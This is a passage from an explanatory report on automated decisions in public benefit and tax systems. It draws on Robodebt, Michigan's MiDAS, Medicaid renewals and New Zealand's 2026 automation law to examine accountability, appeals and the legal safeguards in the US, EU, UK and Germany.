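The department says it assessed routine applications 87% faster. That saves a lot of time, but it doesn't show whether the approvals were right. Immigration lawyers and researchers have also objected that a model trained on past decisions can learn the officers' prejudices.

The ban on automatic refusals only partly answers this objection. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 applicants, and 900 people in each deserve a visa. The system approves 600 people from the first group and 300 from the second, all correctly. Officers see the remaining deserving applicants, 300 from the first group and 600 from the second. If they wrongly refuse one in ten of these, they refuse 30 people from the first group and 60 from the second. The second group suffers twice as many wrong refusals, even though the system refused nobody and the officers treated everyone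 alike. Its members also wait longer on average. The department would have to publish approval rates for each group before anyone could see such a gap.

#### Automatic renewal of Medicaid

Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, covers tens of millions of people. States run it and usually check each person's eligibility once a year. Federal rules require a state to look first at records it can already get, such as wage data. If these show that the person still qualifies, the state renews the coverage without requiring anything from them. Otherwise it sends a form, and people who don't return it lose their insurance.

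States had suspended these checks during the pandemic and restarted them in 2023. KFF, a health policy research organisation, counted more than 56 million people who kept their coverage over the following year and a half, about six in ten of them through automatic renewal. About 25 million lost it. In roughly seven in ten of those cases, the state ended coverage for a procedural reason, such as a missing form, without establishing that the person was ineligible. Automatic renewal avoided this risk because people didn't have to return a form.

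But twenty-nine states and the District of Columbia had set up the process wrongly. Children qualify for Medicaid at higher family incomes than their parents do. If wage records showed that a mother might earn too much but her son clearly still qualified, the state should have renewed his coverage and sent a form only for her. These states' systems checked the household as a unit and sent a form for both. If she didn't return it, he lost his insurance too. After the federal government intervened in August 2023, nearly 500,000 people, many of them children, were due to get their coverage back.

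The program that approved renewals refused none of these families itself, but when it didn't approve a renewal, a process began that ended in refusal unless somebody replied. One-way automation protects people only if an official reviews the cases the system doesn't approve, and Medicaid often had no such step for people who didn't reply.

Automatic renewal can also keep people covered after they no longer qualify, since wage records may be several months old. The records will be less useful from 2027, when many adults will have to show that they work, study or volunteer for 80 hours a month. Wage records can help confirm that someone has a job, but they don't include volunteer hours.

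### Four conditions for deciding without a person

Judging from these cases, one condition for a fully automated decision to be reasonable is that the rule leaves no discretion. New Zealand's government accepts this condition. An agency can test for it by asking whether two trained officials with the same facts would always reach the same answer. Carer's Allowance fails this test for carers with irregular pay, because an official has to choose whether to average their earnings and over what period.

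The data must also record the exact fact the rule depends on, for the right period. HMRC's figures for carers covered the right weeks but left out expenses. An annual tax record can't show what someone earned in a particular fortnight. An agency can check this before it builds anything by writing down what the rule requires and what the database records, then comparing the two.

For a decision to do without manual review, its errors must be quick and cheap to notice and undo. The British reassessment is neither quick nor cheap, since it comes up to 11 years after the original decisions and costs £75 million. Changing the rule can help, as the planned taper for carers will.

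Finally, the outcome should favour the person, or an official should review it before it takes effect. An unanswered letter doesn't count as a review, because people who have moved or are ill can't object to something they haven't seen. Under this condition an agency couldn't issue debts automatically, though a program could calculate a proposed debt for an official to check.

An approval can also end up harming the recipient, as it did when DWP asked Helen to return her weekly payments. An agency that approves payments automatically should therefore limit what it reclaims from people who told it the truth. It also needs protection against people who lie, as Michigan's pandemic payments to impostors showed. Staff can investigate a random sample of automatic approvals to estimate how many are wrong.

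The table applies the four conditions to a Medicaid renewal based on wage records and to New Zealand's suspension of payments when a review form seemed to be missing.

| Condition | Medicaid renewal | New Zealand suspension |
|---|---|---|
| No discretion | Met: income is within the limit or it isn't | Met: the law required suspension after the deadline |
| Right fact, right period | Mostly met: records show income but can be months old | Not met: an unprocessed form could look like a missing one |
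| Cheap and quick to undo | Mostly met: the patient stays insured and the state can correct the error later | Not met: some people were owed almost NZ$3,000, and the law didn't allow compensation |
| Favourable, or reviewed first | Met: coverage continues | Not met: payments stopped before staff had read the forms |

The Medicaid column describes only the renewals. Ending a child's coverage because a parent didn't return a form is part of the same process, but it would fail the last condition.

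Someone could object that the conditions are too strict for cases like the £100 penalty HMRC automatically charges for a late tax return. Few people would want an official to study each case first. HMRC knows when the return arrived, the amount is fixed, and cancelling the penalty costs little. But the penalty is an unfavourable decision, and the law excuses people who had a good reason to be late, which a program can't judge from a date. The best argument for an exception is that the sum is small and HMRC can wait to collect it until any appeal is over. That argument is weaker if the sum is larger or the agency takes the money straight from someone's benefit.

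The conditions also assume that the rule is right. New Zealand's program followed the law when it stopped pensioners' winter heating payments. The ministry could have found that an exemption was missing by running the new rule on its existing records before any payments depended on it. The test would have listed thousands of pensioners about to lose their payments, and an official could have asked whether the government intended that.

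## Who answers for an automated decision

An agency is legally responsible for the debts it issues, whether an official or a program calculates them. But someone who receives a wrong demand also needs to find a person who can explain the decision, show them the evidence and change the result. When an official has investigated the case, the recipient can usually find that person through the file.

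### What an investigator's file contains

Suppose an official had investigated Ruth Mercer's £300 discrepancy and wrongly decided that she owed the money. The file would contain the official's name, the reasons for the decision and copies of the records behind it. Ruth could see the two identical payroll entries and point them out. If the official's manager then read three more files involving the same employer, they might spot the fault and stop the office from issuing more of these debts.

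| Element of accountability | With an investigator's file | With an automated debt |
|---|---|---|
| A named decision-maker | The official who decided the case | Several people who each designed, built or approved part of the system |
| Reasons | The official's note of the facts and the rule | A sum of money, and perhaps a formula |
| Evidence the person can contest | Payslips, the employer's reply, notes of calls | Two earnings figures that differ |
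| A route for repeated errors to reach someone able to stop them | Officials who see similar cases and tell a manager | Separate complaints from people who don't know about each other |

In the automated version, responsibility is spread across many people. A policy official chose the rule, a contractor coded it and a manager approved the £50 threshold. Each of them can truthfully say they didn't decide Ruth's case. Adding an official's signature doesn't solve this if the official couldn't have changed the result. Australia's aged care assessors found this when their department blamed them.

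A program can record which rule it applied, but not why anyone believed the figures. The agency's letter might explain the 50p rule, which Ruth already knows, but omit the list of payments that would show her the mistake.

Without proper files, it is also hard to count the people a faulty rule affected. Nobody had tagged Robodebt cases as such, so when the Royal Commission wanted to know how many had reached the tribunal, staff had to inspect debt files by hand. Carney says they looked for runs of suspiciously steady fortnightly earnings, a sign of averaged income. Doing the same for internal reviews wasn't feasible, so nobody knows how many of those failed.

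Manual files can be poor too. Deanna Amato's file contained a tick showing that an official had checked her record, although the debt was almost entirely wrong. But the file also recorded what the official had done and when, and those steps later appeared in the agreed facts of her court case.

### How the burden of proof moves to the person

An agency can shift the burden of proof without a change in the law. It sends someone a letter with an earnings figure and a deadline. If the person doesn't reply, the program treats the figure as correct and issues a debt. The agency can then start collecting without an official having to show that it paid too much, and the debt stands unless the person disproves it.

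In 2018 Renée Leon, the new head of Australia's Department of Human Services, asked her chief counsel whether Robodebt was lawful. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) reports Leon's account of the answer: a decision-maker may rely on the best evidence available at the time, and people had had an opportunity to update their information. The commission rejected this defence because "best evidence available" has no particular legal status. An agency needs evidence that can support its decision.

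The difference matters because the agency controls how much evidence it gathers. Once Centrelink stopped asking employers for payroll records, the averaged tax figure became the best evidence it had, but the figure was no more reliable than before as evidence of what someone earned in a particular fortnight.

Claimants know where they worked and have a duty to report their earnings, so asking them for information is reasonable. A claimant who ignores a letter may have broken that duty and still owe nothing. Centrelink's older process treated failing to reply and owing money as separate matters. An officer could penalise a person for not replying, but still got the earnings figures from the employer.

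### Why appeals correct few errors

A tribunal can do the investigating that the agency skipped, but only if someone appeals. Most people with a wrong debt don't, and some never learn that there is anything to appeal against.

Kohl, a law professor who has represented claimants, writes in *Automated Stategraft* that Michigan's unemployment agency sent fraud findings to out-of-date addresses, in many cases six or more years after the person had last dealt with it. Kohl explains that a finding became final after 30 days even if the notice never arrived, and a judge then couldn't consider whether it was right. The agency later reversed thousands of unappealed findings in its own review, but in 2024 Kohl wrote that it was still taking wages and tax refunds from some people who had missed the deadline.

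Michigan improved its notices. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) describes a settlement in which the agency promised to send fraud findings by post as well as email and to delay collection during an appeal. Both changes help people who can still receive the agency's letters, but a posted notice doesn't help someone who has moved.

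In Australia, people first had to go through two internal reviews, although the law required only one. The department allowed itself 49 days for the formal review, and Carney says it often took much longer. People also had to find old payslips, and someone with an A$600 debt might sensibly pay it rather than spend weeks asking a former employer for them.

Obstacles that each stop only some people can together stop nearly everyone from getting a wrong decision corrected. In an invented example, an agency raises a wrong debt against each of 1,000 people. Of these people, 800 receive and read the letter, 400 of those realise that the agency has made a mistake, 200 of those still have the records to prove it, and 100 of those ask for an internal review. If every review fails and 20 people go on to the tribunal, 980 wrong debts remain even if the tribunal corrects every one it hears.

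Carney calculates that the real figure for Robodebt was even lower, with about one debt in 2,000 reaching the tribunal. His calculation uses the Royal Commission's total of 794,000 debts against 526,000 people. The compensation ruling gives 433,000 people, so the two totals evidently cover different things. On Carney's figures, the tribunal heard about 400 cases and ruled against the scheme in around 210.

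Few people appealed, so the rejection rate of 0.03% (210 out of 794,000) doesn't show that the scheme was accurate. The department used averaging in roughly 52% to 66% of the debts it raised between 2017-18 and 2019-20, according to the Attorney-General's Department.

Appeals can still help an agency find faulty rules. A single well-reasoned ruling may identify a rule that affects thousands of other people, but it will help them only if someone at the agency reads it and can change the rule.

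### Why rulings against Robodebt didn't stop it

The tribunal that heard Robodebt cases could replace a wrong decision with the right one, but its ruling applied only to the person who had appealed. At the first level, hearings were private and the tribunal didn't publish its reasons. If the department had appealed, the case would have moved to a second level where hearings were public. The department would then have found it much harder to keep averaging other people's earnings after losing.

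The department didn't appeal against any of the 210 or so rulings. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the Royal Commission as saying that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions". In effect, the department cancelled the debts of the few people who won and continued to average everyone else's earnings.

Tribunal rulings weren't the only warnings. The table follows the Attorney-General's Department's summary of the commission's findings.

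| Date | Warning | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | A tribunal member rules against an averaged debt | The department's own case summary finds no grounds for appeal, but averaging continues |
| July 2017 | The barrister Peter Hanks criticises the scheme at a conference | The department's head receives a summary that evening and seeks no legal advice |
| March 2018 | Leon, the new head, learns of a critical ruling and asks whether the department made an error | The chief counsel sends her the ruling and says it didn't |
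| August 2018 | A law firm sends the Department of Social Services unfavourable draft advice | Officials never have the advice finalised |
| March 2019 | Government lawyers advise on a claimant's court case | The department tries to avoid a ruling on averaging |

Elizabeth Bundy, who ran internal reviews, admitted she had never read the March 2017 ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). Her branch had included it in a list of cases for the chief counsel, who accepted that she should have set up a system to monitor such rulings but had not. The commission put much of the blame on a culture that discouraged officials from questioning the scheme.

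An agency is entitled to disagree with a tribunal member. But as Justice Murphy pointed out when he approved the first compensation settlement, the government should have either followed the rulings or appealed so that a court could decide the question. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) quotes his conclusion that this could have spared many people hardship and distress.

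The Ombudsman's office had missed its own chance to question whether averaging was legal. Its 2017 report didn't test this. In early 2019 the office drafted a follow-up report with a section on the subject, but Leon asked the Ombudsman, Michael Manthorpe, to remove the section, partly because a court was about to consider the issue. She told him the legal position was "not uncertain", and he removed the section within a week.

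Later that month, government lawyers sent Leon draft advice that cast serious doubt on averaging, but she didn't correct what she had told him. The commission found her statement misleading. It also found that the real purpose of the request was to avoid public scrutiny.

Each of these people relied on someone else to check the law. Leon relied on her chief counsel, which the commission considered reasonable when she was new to the job. The minister, Michael Keenan, relied on a briefing that claimed the Ombudsman had endorsed the scheme's accuracy. If he had read the Ombudsman's report closely, he would have found that it didn't support the claim.

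The government took 32 months from the March 2017 ruling to concede that averaging was unlawful. Officials could have ignored rulings against manual decisions in the same way, and some of these debts were manual, but automation made the delay more harmful. According to Carney, Robodebt produced about 20,000 debts in a week, as many as officials had previously produced in a year.

### When a letter isn't a decision

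Australian tribunals and courts can usually review only a decision, which since a 1990 High Court ruling has generally meant the final result of a process. Carney says the department took advantage of this during Robodebt by refusing or delaying the formal decision people needed before going to the tribunal. Without that decision, people had to keep arguing with the department or give up.

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a tax official entered details into a template, and a computer system generated a letter offering to accept about A$839,000, including interest, if Mr Pintarich paid by a set date. He paid. The tax office later called the letter a mistake and demanded more interest.

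The Full Federal Court held, by two to one, that the tax office had never decided to waive the extra interest. The majority said that a decision normally requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The letter was an outward act, but no official had considered whether to waive the interest. Justice Kerr dissented, noting that automated systems were already challenging the idea that a person's reasoning comes before every decision.

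The ruling depended on what one official had and hadn't considered when preparing the letter, so it doesn't make every automated debt invalid. Australian social security law, by contrast, expressly treats a computer program's decision as if the head of the department had made it.

Where the law has no such rule, the majority's approach could let an agency disown a favourable letter because no official had thought about its contents. It could also leave someone who received an unfavourable letter with no decision to appeal against.

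Carney wants social security law to define a decision more broadly, so that it covers, for instance, an algorithm assigning unemployed people to levels of support. But he wouldn't let people appeal against a flag that only selects them for investigation, because a human investigator also has to choose which files to open. This boundary is sensible as long as the agency keeps paying people while it investigates them, but if a flag stops someone's payment, that person needs a way to challenge it.

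### Suing officials, contractors and the state

In Michigan, people wrongly found to have committed fraud sued the state in one case and the officials and contractors behind MiDAS in another. *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019) was a ruling in the second case, a federal lawsuit. American officials have qualified immunity, which protects them from paying damages unless they violated a constitutional right that was already clearly established.

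The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan, refused to dismiss the main claim against the officials on this ground. It held that the claimants had plausibly alleged that the agency took their property without adequate notice or a chance to be heard, and that their right to both was clearly established. It rejected their claims of unequal treatment and unreasonable seizure.

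At that early stage, the court had to assume the claimants' allegations were true. Its ruling let the case continue without finding anyone liable or awarding money. The contractors remained in the lawsuit, but the claimants still had to show that the contractors had acted on the state's behalf and caused the harm.

The contractors later argued that human examiners had decided most of the cases. Because the files were unclear, the court had to work out from system records whether an employee whose name appeared beside a step had decided anything.

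In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), Michigan's Supreme Court held by four votes to three that people could seek damages from the state for violating their due process rights under the state constitution, even though no statute provided for such claims. The court allowed for exceptions, such as when the legislature has already created an adequate remedy. It didn't decide whether the agency had violated each claimant's rights or how much it owed them.

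The parties settled for US$20 million, and a Michigan court approved the agreement in January 2024. Carr reports that about 3,000 people shared the money after waiting nearly nine years, which works out at roughly $6,700 each before legal costs. The settlement gave them more than the agency had wrongly claimed from them. But some 40,000 people had faced fraud accusations from MiDAS, so the settlement reached fewer than one in 12 of them.

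*Bauserman* is binding only in Michigan, but its approach is more useful to claimants than suing individuals, because they don't have to prove which official or company caused their loss. Its weakness is that the state pays and no individual has to answer for the system. Australia's Royal Commission dealt with individual responsibility separately, by referring some people to the public service, anti-corruption and police authorities in a sealed chapter of its report.

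### Carney's test of Australia's reforms

Carney has tested whether Australia's reforms since the Royal Commission would stop another Robodebt. He ruled against the original scheme as a tribunal member, so he knows the system well but isn't a neutral observer. He imagines an equally harmful but lawful scheme, and another that uses a sophisticated machine-learning model. For each, he asks how people would discover the automation, how they could challenge it, whether one person's successful challenge would help others, and whether the government would then fix the system.

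Carney thinks the protections for discovery are still weak. From 10 December 2026, agencies may have to disclose that they use automation, but not how it works. The workings could stay secret in Cabinet documents. In its *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the Australian Government accepted all 56 of the commission's numbered recommendations, at least in principle. But Carney notes that it refused to repeal the automatic freedom of information exemption for Cabinet documents.

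It has become easier to challenge a decision. A new tribunal replaced the old one in October 2024, and it can publish anonymised versions of important rulings, so a department can no longer keep a defeat private just by not appealing. The tribunal had finished about 4,360 social security cases by the end of June 2025 and had published 104 social security rulings by the end of July. Carney's main concern is that so few people reach the tribunal. His figure of one in 2,000 may be too pessimistic for a future scheme because it comes from a period when the department was obstructing appeals.

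The new tribunal's president can also report a repeated error to ministers, departments and the Administrative Review Council, a watchdog that the reforms revived. The department concerned then has three months to say what it has done in response. But agencies still have to learn from the rulings. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman examined four agencies in 2024, none had a public, agency-wide plan for doing so, and some left tribunal cases mainly to their lawyers.

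The president first used this power in December 2024, to refer an error in Centrelink's computers. They had been misallocating earnings when a pay period overlapped two benefit fortnights, which caused at least 100,000 overpayments and underpayments. A senior tribunal panel had ruled on the issue that August. The referral put the problem before the council, but the council declined to hold an inquiry.

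Carney credits the department with pausing debt recovery fairly promptly after the ruling. But the Ombudsman reports that the department then announced it would recalculate the debts using its own reading of the law, not the tribunal's. The legal question went through the courts in a separate case, and the High Court settled it in 2026. This was still better than Robodebt, because the dispute was public and a court resolved it.

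Carney concludes that the reforms have largely restored protection for people who appeal, but do too little to stop a harmful system quickly. A system as fast as Robodebt could issue 260,000 debts in the three months a department has to answer one referral. He therefore wants a regulator that looks for harm without waiting for complaints and can enforce its findings. He also suggests starting new schemes as trials, since governments rarely consult anyone about a large savings measure before announcing it in the budget.

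### Whether automated decisions can be easier to trace

Automation could improve accountability, because a program can record the data it used, the version of the rule it applied and the time of each step for every case. Officials often record much less. Two carers in Britain could get different answers from two officials about identical payslips, and nobody could tell why unless both officials wrote down their reasons.

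The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that automated decisions have a clear route for review, that each system be explained in plain language, and that independent experts have access to the rules and algorithms. It also suggested a body to audit automated systems for technical faults, unfairness and bias, but it didn't propose a ban on automated decisions. An agency could also name an official responsible for each rule, with the authority to switch it off.

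These measures would have made a real difference to Robodebt. According to Carney, even the experienced lawyers who challenged the scheme in court didn't know exactly how it worked. If the department had published the averaging rule in 2016, an expert could have used simple arithmetic to show that it produced false debts for people with irregular earnings, without waiting for one of them to find their payslips and appeal. And if each debt based on averaged income had been labelled that way, the department could have quickly listed everyone affected.

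But good records of what a program did can't establish whether its data were true. An auditor who checked only the log of Ruth's case would see a correct calculation and find nothing wrong. To discover that Ruth's employer had filed one payment twice, the auditor would have to look at a sample of cases and contact the people or their employers, which the agency had stopped doing.

The auditor would also need the power to make an agency act. An auditor who could only publish reports would still depend on the agency to heed them, and in 2019 the department asked the Ombudsman to leave out his doubts. The commission's proposal covers monitoring and auditing but doesn't mention suspending a faulty system. In July 2026 the Australian government promised a framework for automated decisions, but Carney found too little detail to judge whether anyone would enforce it.

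## What the law requires before an automated decision

Tribunals and auditors usually examine a faulty system after it has issued decisions. Legislatures can intervene earlier by setting requirements an agency must meet before it takes money from someone. Some legislatures require the agency to verify a data match. Others give people a right to human involvement, or permit automation only under certain conditions.

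Ruth Mercer's case can test each approach. The tax record lists her March earnings as £1,400, but she earned £800. Her agency wants a program to issue a £300 debt without anyone opening the file.

### Verification before a benefit is cut

Under the U.S. *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988*, an agency can't refuse, stop or reduce a federal benefit because of a data match until it has independently verified the information. It must also send the person its findings, explain how to contest them, and wait until the reply period ends, which is 30 days unless the benefit has its own deadline.

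Congress's definition of verification closely fits undeclared income, because it requires the agency to investigate and confirm how much income there was, whether the person actually had it for their own use, and when they had it. Ruth's debt would fail this test because the extra £600 never reached her. The false debt against Daniel, the invented Australian warehouse worker, would fail because a yearly total doesn't show in which fortnights he earned the money.

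The duty to verify applies even if the person doesn't reply. Under Robodebt and MiDAS, people could be charged a debt based on an unconfirmed figure just because they missed a deadline.

The Act doesn't expressly require a person to do the verifying. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Data Integration and Individual Rights* describes verification as confirmation through "manual investigative processes", but an agency might argue that a program could query a second database instead. That query would help Ruth only if the second database had its own source, such as her bank. A database that relied on the same payroll filing would contain the same duplicate.

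#### Exceptions to the American rule

An agency can skip independent verification if its Data Integrity Board, a panel of senior officials, has a high degree of confidence in the data. According to the Social Security Administration (1997), this exception covers only a person's identity and the amount of benefit paid under a federal programme. The exception makes sense when one benefit office tells another what it pays someone, because the first office knows its own payments. Wages reported by an employer don't qualify, so the agency would still have to verify Ruth's independently. Even when the exception applies, the Social Security Administration has to notify the person before acting.

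The U.S. Code excludes from the Act matches of tax information for tax administration and for certain programmes that intercept tax refunds. An agency might therefore have to verify a match before it cuts someone's benefit, but follow different rules when it later collects a debt from their refund.

The 1988 Act also covers state agencies that use federal records. For food benefits, a regulation published on FindLaw bars a state from cutting a household's payments because of a federal match until it has verified the information and sent a notice. The Act doesn't cover comparisons that use only a state's own records. Michigan's agency relied heavily on wage reports that employers had filed with the state, so the Act probably didn't apply to many of the MiDAS cases.

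The US Department of Labor issued guidance on unemployment benefits in October 2015, shortly after Michigan switched off its automatic fraud findings. The guidance requires states to verify the results of a match and give the claimant a chance to respond before making an adverse decision. The department can put pressure on states through the money it gives them to run their programmes, but this is less useful to a claimant who needs a wrong debt cancelled quickly.

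Suing a federal agency under the 1988 Act is also difficult. To win damages, a person generally has to show that the agency broke the law intentionally or wilfully, not just negligently.

In March 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified records with one another, as far as the law allowed. A presidential order can't repeal a statute, so agencies must still verify matches. But more sharing means more matches, and agencies will need more investigators to verify them all.

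### The European right to human involvement

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal effects or affect them in a similarly significant way. A £300 debt has a legal effect, so the article would cover Ruth's case. Article 22 applies equally to fixed rules and machine learning.

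Article 22 makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires and for people who give explicit consent. Public agencies usually rely on a third exception, which lets EU or national law authorise the decision if that law includes suitable safeguards. A parliament could therefore let a program issue Ruth's debt and give her the right to have a person review it afterwards. For a public agency, Article 22 mostly requires the legislature's permission and doesn't guarantee that anyone will investigate before the decision.

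#### What counts as meaningful involvement

An agency can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR just by having an employee sign off on an automated decision. In guidelines adopted in 2018, European data protection authorities explained that human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

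An official with 48 seconds to approve Ruth's debt would fail this test, and so would one whose software had no option for rejecting it. It is less clear whether a conscientious official would pass if they studied the tax record for half an hour but had no power to ask for a payslip. The guidelines say an official should consider all the relevant data, which certainly includes Ruth's payslip, but an agency could argue that its official considered everything in the file.

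#### When a score is already a decision

The EU's Court of Justice considered another way to avoid Article 22 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit reference agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but it gave her only general information because it regarded the details as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a score and that the bank had made the decision.

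In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that when the German credit agency SCHUFA calculated a person's score, that was itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on the score. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost every application for a consumer loan. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score, and the bank could not have explained a score it hadn't calculated.

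The court also described Article 22 as a prohibition, so it protects people even if they don't object. In February 2025 the court ruled in an Austrian credit case that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to produce an automated result, and that providing a complex formula isn't enough.

SCHUFA matters to benefit agencies because many describe their systems as advisory. Suppose a program gives Ruth a high risk score, and officials stop payments to 98 of every 100 people with such scores. A court could find that the score decided her case, even if the procedure manual called it advisory. But if officials investigate everyone with a high score and clear half of them, the score is much closer to a flag for investigation.

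The SCHUFA ruling doesn't set a percentage for how often officials must agree with a flag before the flag counts as the decision. Officials who carefully check a very accurate flag would also agree with it nearly every time, so a court would need to know what they did in each case. The case involved two separate organisations, so courts may still have to settle how far its reasoning applies when one agency both produces the score and acts on it.

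### Britain's looser rule

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with a more permissive rule, in force since February 2026. An organisation used to need consent, a contract or legal authorisation to make a significant decision based solely on automated processing. Now it can generally make one as long as it informs the person about the decision and lets them comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene.

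These safeguards do not require a human to intervene before the decision takes effect. Ruth could receive the £300 demand first and ask for human intervention afterwards.

The stricter approach still applies to sensitive information, including data about health or ethnicity. A decision that used Ruth's medical records would need either her explicit consent or a substantial public interest together with a legal or contractual basis. Her earnings aren't in this category, even though a mistake about them could leave her unable to pay the rent.

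Removing human review from benefit decisions is a smaller change than it looks, because Parliament has already authorised automated decisions. The *Decisions and Appeals* part of the Social Security Act 1998 allows a benefit decision to be made by "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". The officer has to be responsible for running the computer, but doesn't have to know anything about the claimant.

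Under the 2025 Act, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is no meaningful human involvement. To judge whether involvement is meaningful, an organisation must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, which is the automated assessment of someone's characteristics or behaviour. Parliament didn't specify how much time, evidence or authority the reviewer needs. A minister can specify some of this by regulation, and could require reviewers to obtain evidence or accept a quick sign-off as enough.

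British courts no longer have to follow new rulings from the EU's Court of Justice, though they may take them into account. They might therefore rule differently from courts in the EU on a benefits office that relied heavily on a score.

An agency can choose a stricter policy than the law requires. Social Security Scotland uses fully automated decisions only when the outcome favours the claimant. For Scottish Child Payment, a computer checks the application and makes the award if it meets the criteria. Otherwise the case goes to a member of staff. Under that policy, a program couldn't issue Ruth's debt.

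### Germany's exclusion of discretion

Germany's general law on administrative procedure has allowed fully automated decisions since 2017, but only where specific legislation permits them and an official would have no discretion or room for evaluative judgement. The second requirement resembles one of the four conditions for doing without a reviewer. If the law allowed an official to waive Ruth's debt because of hardship, a program couldn't decide whether to demand the money.

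The limit on discretion wouldn't prevent the mistake in Ruth's case, because halving the difference between two earnings figures takes no discretion, even if one is false.

Other German rules partly fill this gap. Social benefits come under a separate code, which doesn't repeat the limit on discretion. Under that code, an authority may fully automate a decision if there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. It must also consider relevant facts that the person provides and that the program wouldn't have collected, so it couldn't ignore a letter from Ruth explaining the duplicate payment.

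Even if Ruth wrote nothing, the same code would require the authority to establish the facts itself, including those in her favour. It would normally have to hear from her before taking away a benefit, although an exception for adjusting income-related benefits to changed circumstances might cover her future payments. Together, these rules offer her more than the limit on discretion does. But the law lets the agency decide, at least initially, whether a case contains a reason to involve an official, and a program that doesn't check for duplicate payments would miss one in Ruth's case.

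### New Zealand's general power to automate

New Zealand took the opposite approach to Germany's general law. Its Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Act became law on 4 June 2026, according to Parliament's page on the *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026). The government passed it under urgency, which skips the committee stage where the public can comment, Lauren Crimp reported in *Govt pushing law change to allow AI to make benefit decisions*.

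#### Rules-based decisions or any decision

Scott Simpson, who introduced the bill, said programs would make "simple, rules-based decisions", while the Green MP Ricardo Menéndez March called it "a carte blanche expansion" of automated powers. Both quotations appear in a summary on longform.social. Work and Income, the agency that deals with claimants, sided with Simpson. Its *Modernising our processes* (2026) refers to automating "more rules-based processes".

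The bill's text supports Menéndez March's description of how broad the power is. The previous law allowed the Ministry of Social Development to automate decisions only on listed subjects, such as the treatment of some child support payments. The *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill*, as published by New Zealand Legislation, removed that list. It let the ministry approve a system to "make any decision, exercise any power, comply with any obligation" under the legislation it administers, and under welfare programmes that exist outside legislation. It didn't limit this power to decisions based on rules. 1News' *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (2026) quoted the same wording when reporting the final vote.

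A future minister could automate a discretionary decision without asking Parliament again, even if Simpson is right about what the ministry intends to do.

The ministry had already extended automation beyond simple rules. Its *Regulatory Impact Statement Automated decision making in the welfare system* acknowledges that it uses automation "for some processes that contain discretionary decisions". Much of the surrounding explanation is blacked out, mostly under an exemption for legal advice. Labour's Helen White complained about the redactions during the debate. It is hard to see how MPs could judge whether a broad power was necessary without knowing what legal problem it was meant to solve.

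Even so, removing every automated process would have required many more staff. The ministry estimated that granting the Winter Energy Payment by hand to more than 900,000 people would alone take about 600 full-time staff eight weeks. That is a strong argument for automating this payment, which helps its recipients, but a weaker one for a power that also covers suspensions.

#### What programs now decide

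The Ministry of Social Development set out its plans in a disclosure statement for the *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026). The table also includes the ministry's earlier system for child support.

| Process | Decisions that help the person | Decisions that can reduce or stop a payment |
|---|---|---|
| Regular benefit review | Continues the payment if the person confirms their details | Suspends the payment if they don't reply |
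| Medical review | Accepts certain certificates that show no change | Suspends the payment if they don't reply |
| Child turning 18 | None | Removes the child from the parent's benefit |
| Child support received | Renews a hardship payment if nothing has changed | Counts the child support as income |

Each of these follows a fairly clear rule, which fits the government's description. Three of the four also combine helpful decisions with harmful ones.

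The Ministry of Social Development began using the expanded reviews almost at once. According to a notice in the New Zealand Gazette, from 1 July 2026 a computer program could suspend payments to people caring for orphans and other children whose parents couldn't support them, if they missed the deadline. Rules for children turning 18 followed on 4 September, when the ministry's *Instrument amending Welfare Programmes* (2026) also changed nine related programmes. The bill set 30 November for the new medical reviews.

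People must normally get at least 20 working days' notice of a review. The ministry still has to cancel most suspended benefits after eight weeks without a reply, but some pensions only after two years.

#### The ministry's own safeguards

The main safeguard is an Automated Decision-Making Standard, which the ministry writes and approves itself. The new law requires the ministry to consult the Privacy Commissioner and the Human Rights Commission, and the standard must cover seven topics, including accuracy, bias and human oversight. The ministry decides what the standard should require on each topic.

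The New Zealand Gazette's *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2026) contains the current version of the standard. A decision counts as automated if there is no "substantial human involvement", a phrase the standard doesn't define further. Officials may automate discretionary decisions if they identify the legal risks first. The manager accountable for the process, known as the business owner, can then reduce, remove or accept those risks.

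If someone challenges an automated decision, it must be reviewed by a person who has the power to correct it and to look beyond the step the program carried out. This is a better definition of review than many agencies have, and it improves on the 2023 standard, which required only that the review not be automated. A reviewer in Ruth's case could examine the basis for the £1,400 debt and cancel it, but only if Ruth challenged the decision first.

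The standard also requires the ministry to assess a system's accuracy before using it and to monitor the system afterwards. If staff find a problem through monitoring, they must either fix it as soon as practicable or add substantial human involvement. If they choose to fix it, the system can keep running while the business owner accepts the risk, but this doesn't protect people whose payments stop in the meantime.

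The Privacy Commissioner's office welcomed the stronger safeguards but was still concerned that the power was so general. A committee that advises the government on drafting laws also pointed out the risks. The ministry concluded that the safeguards were sufficient. Its chief executive can approve exceptions to them.

#### How Ruth's match would fare

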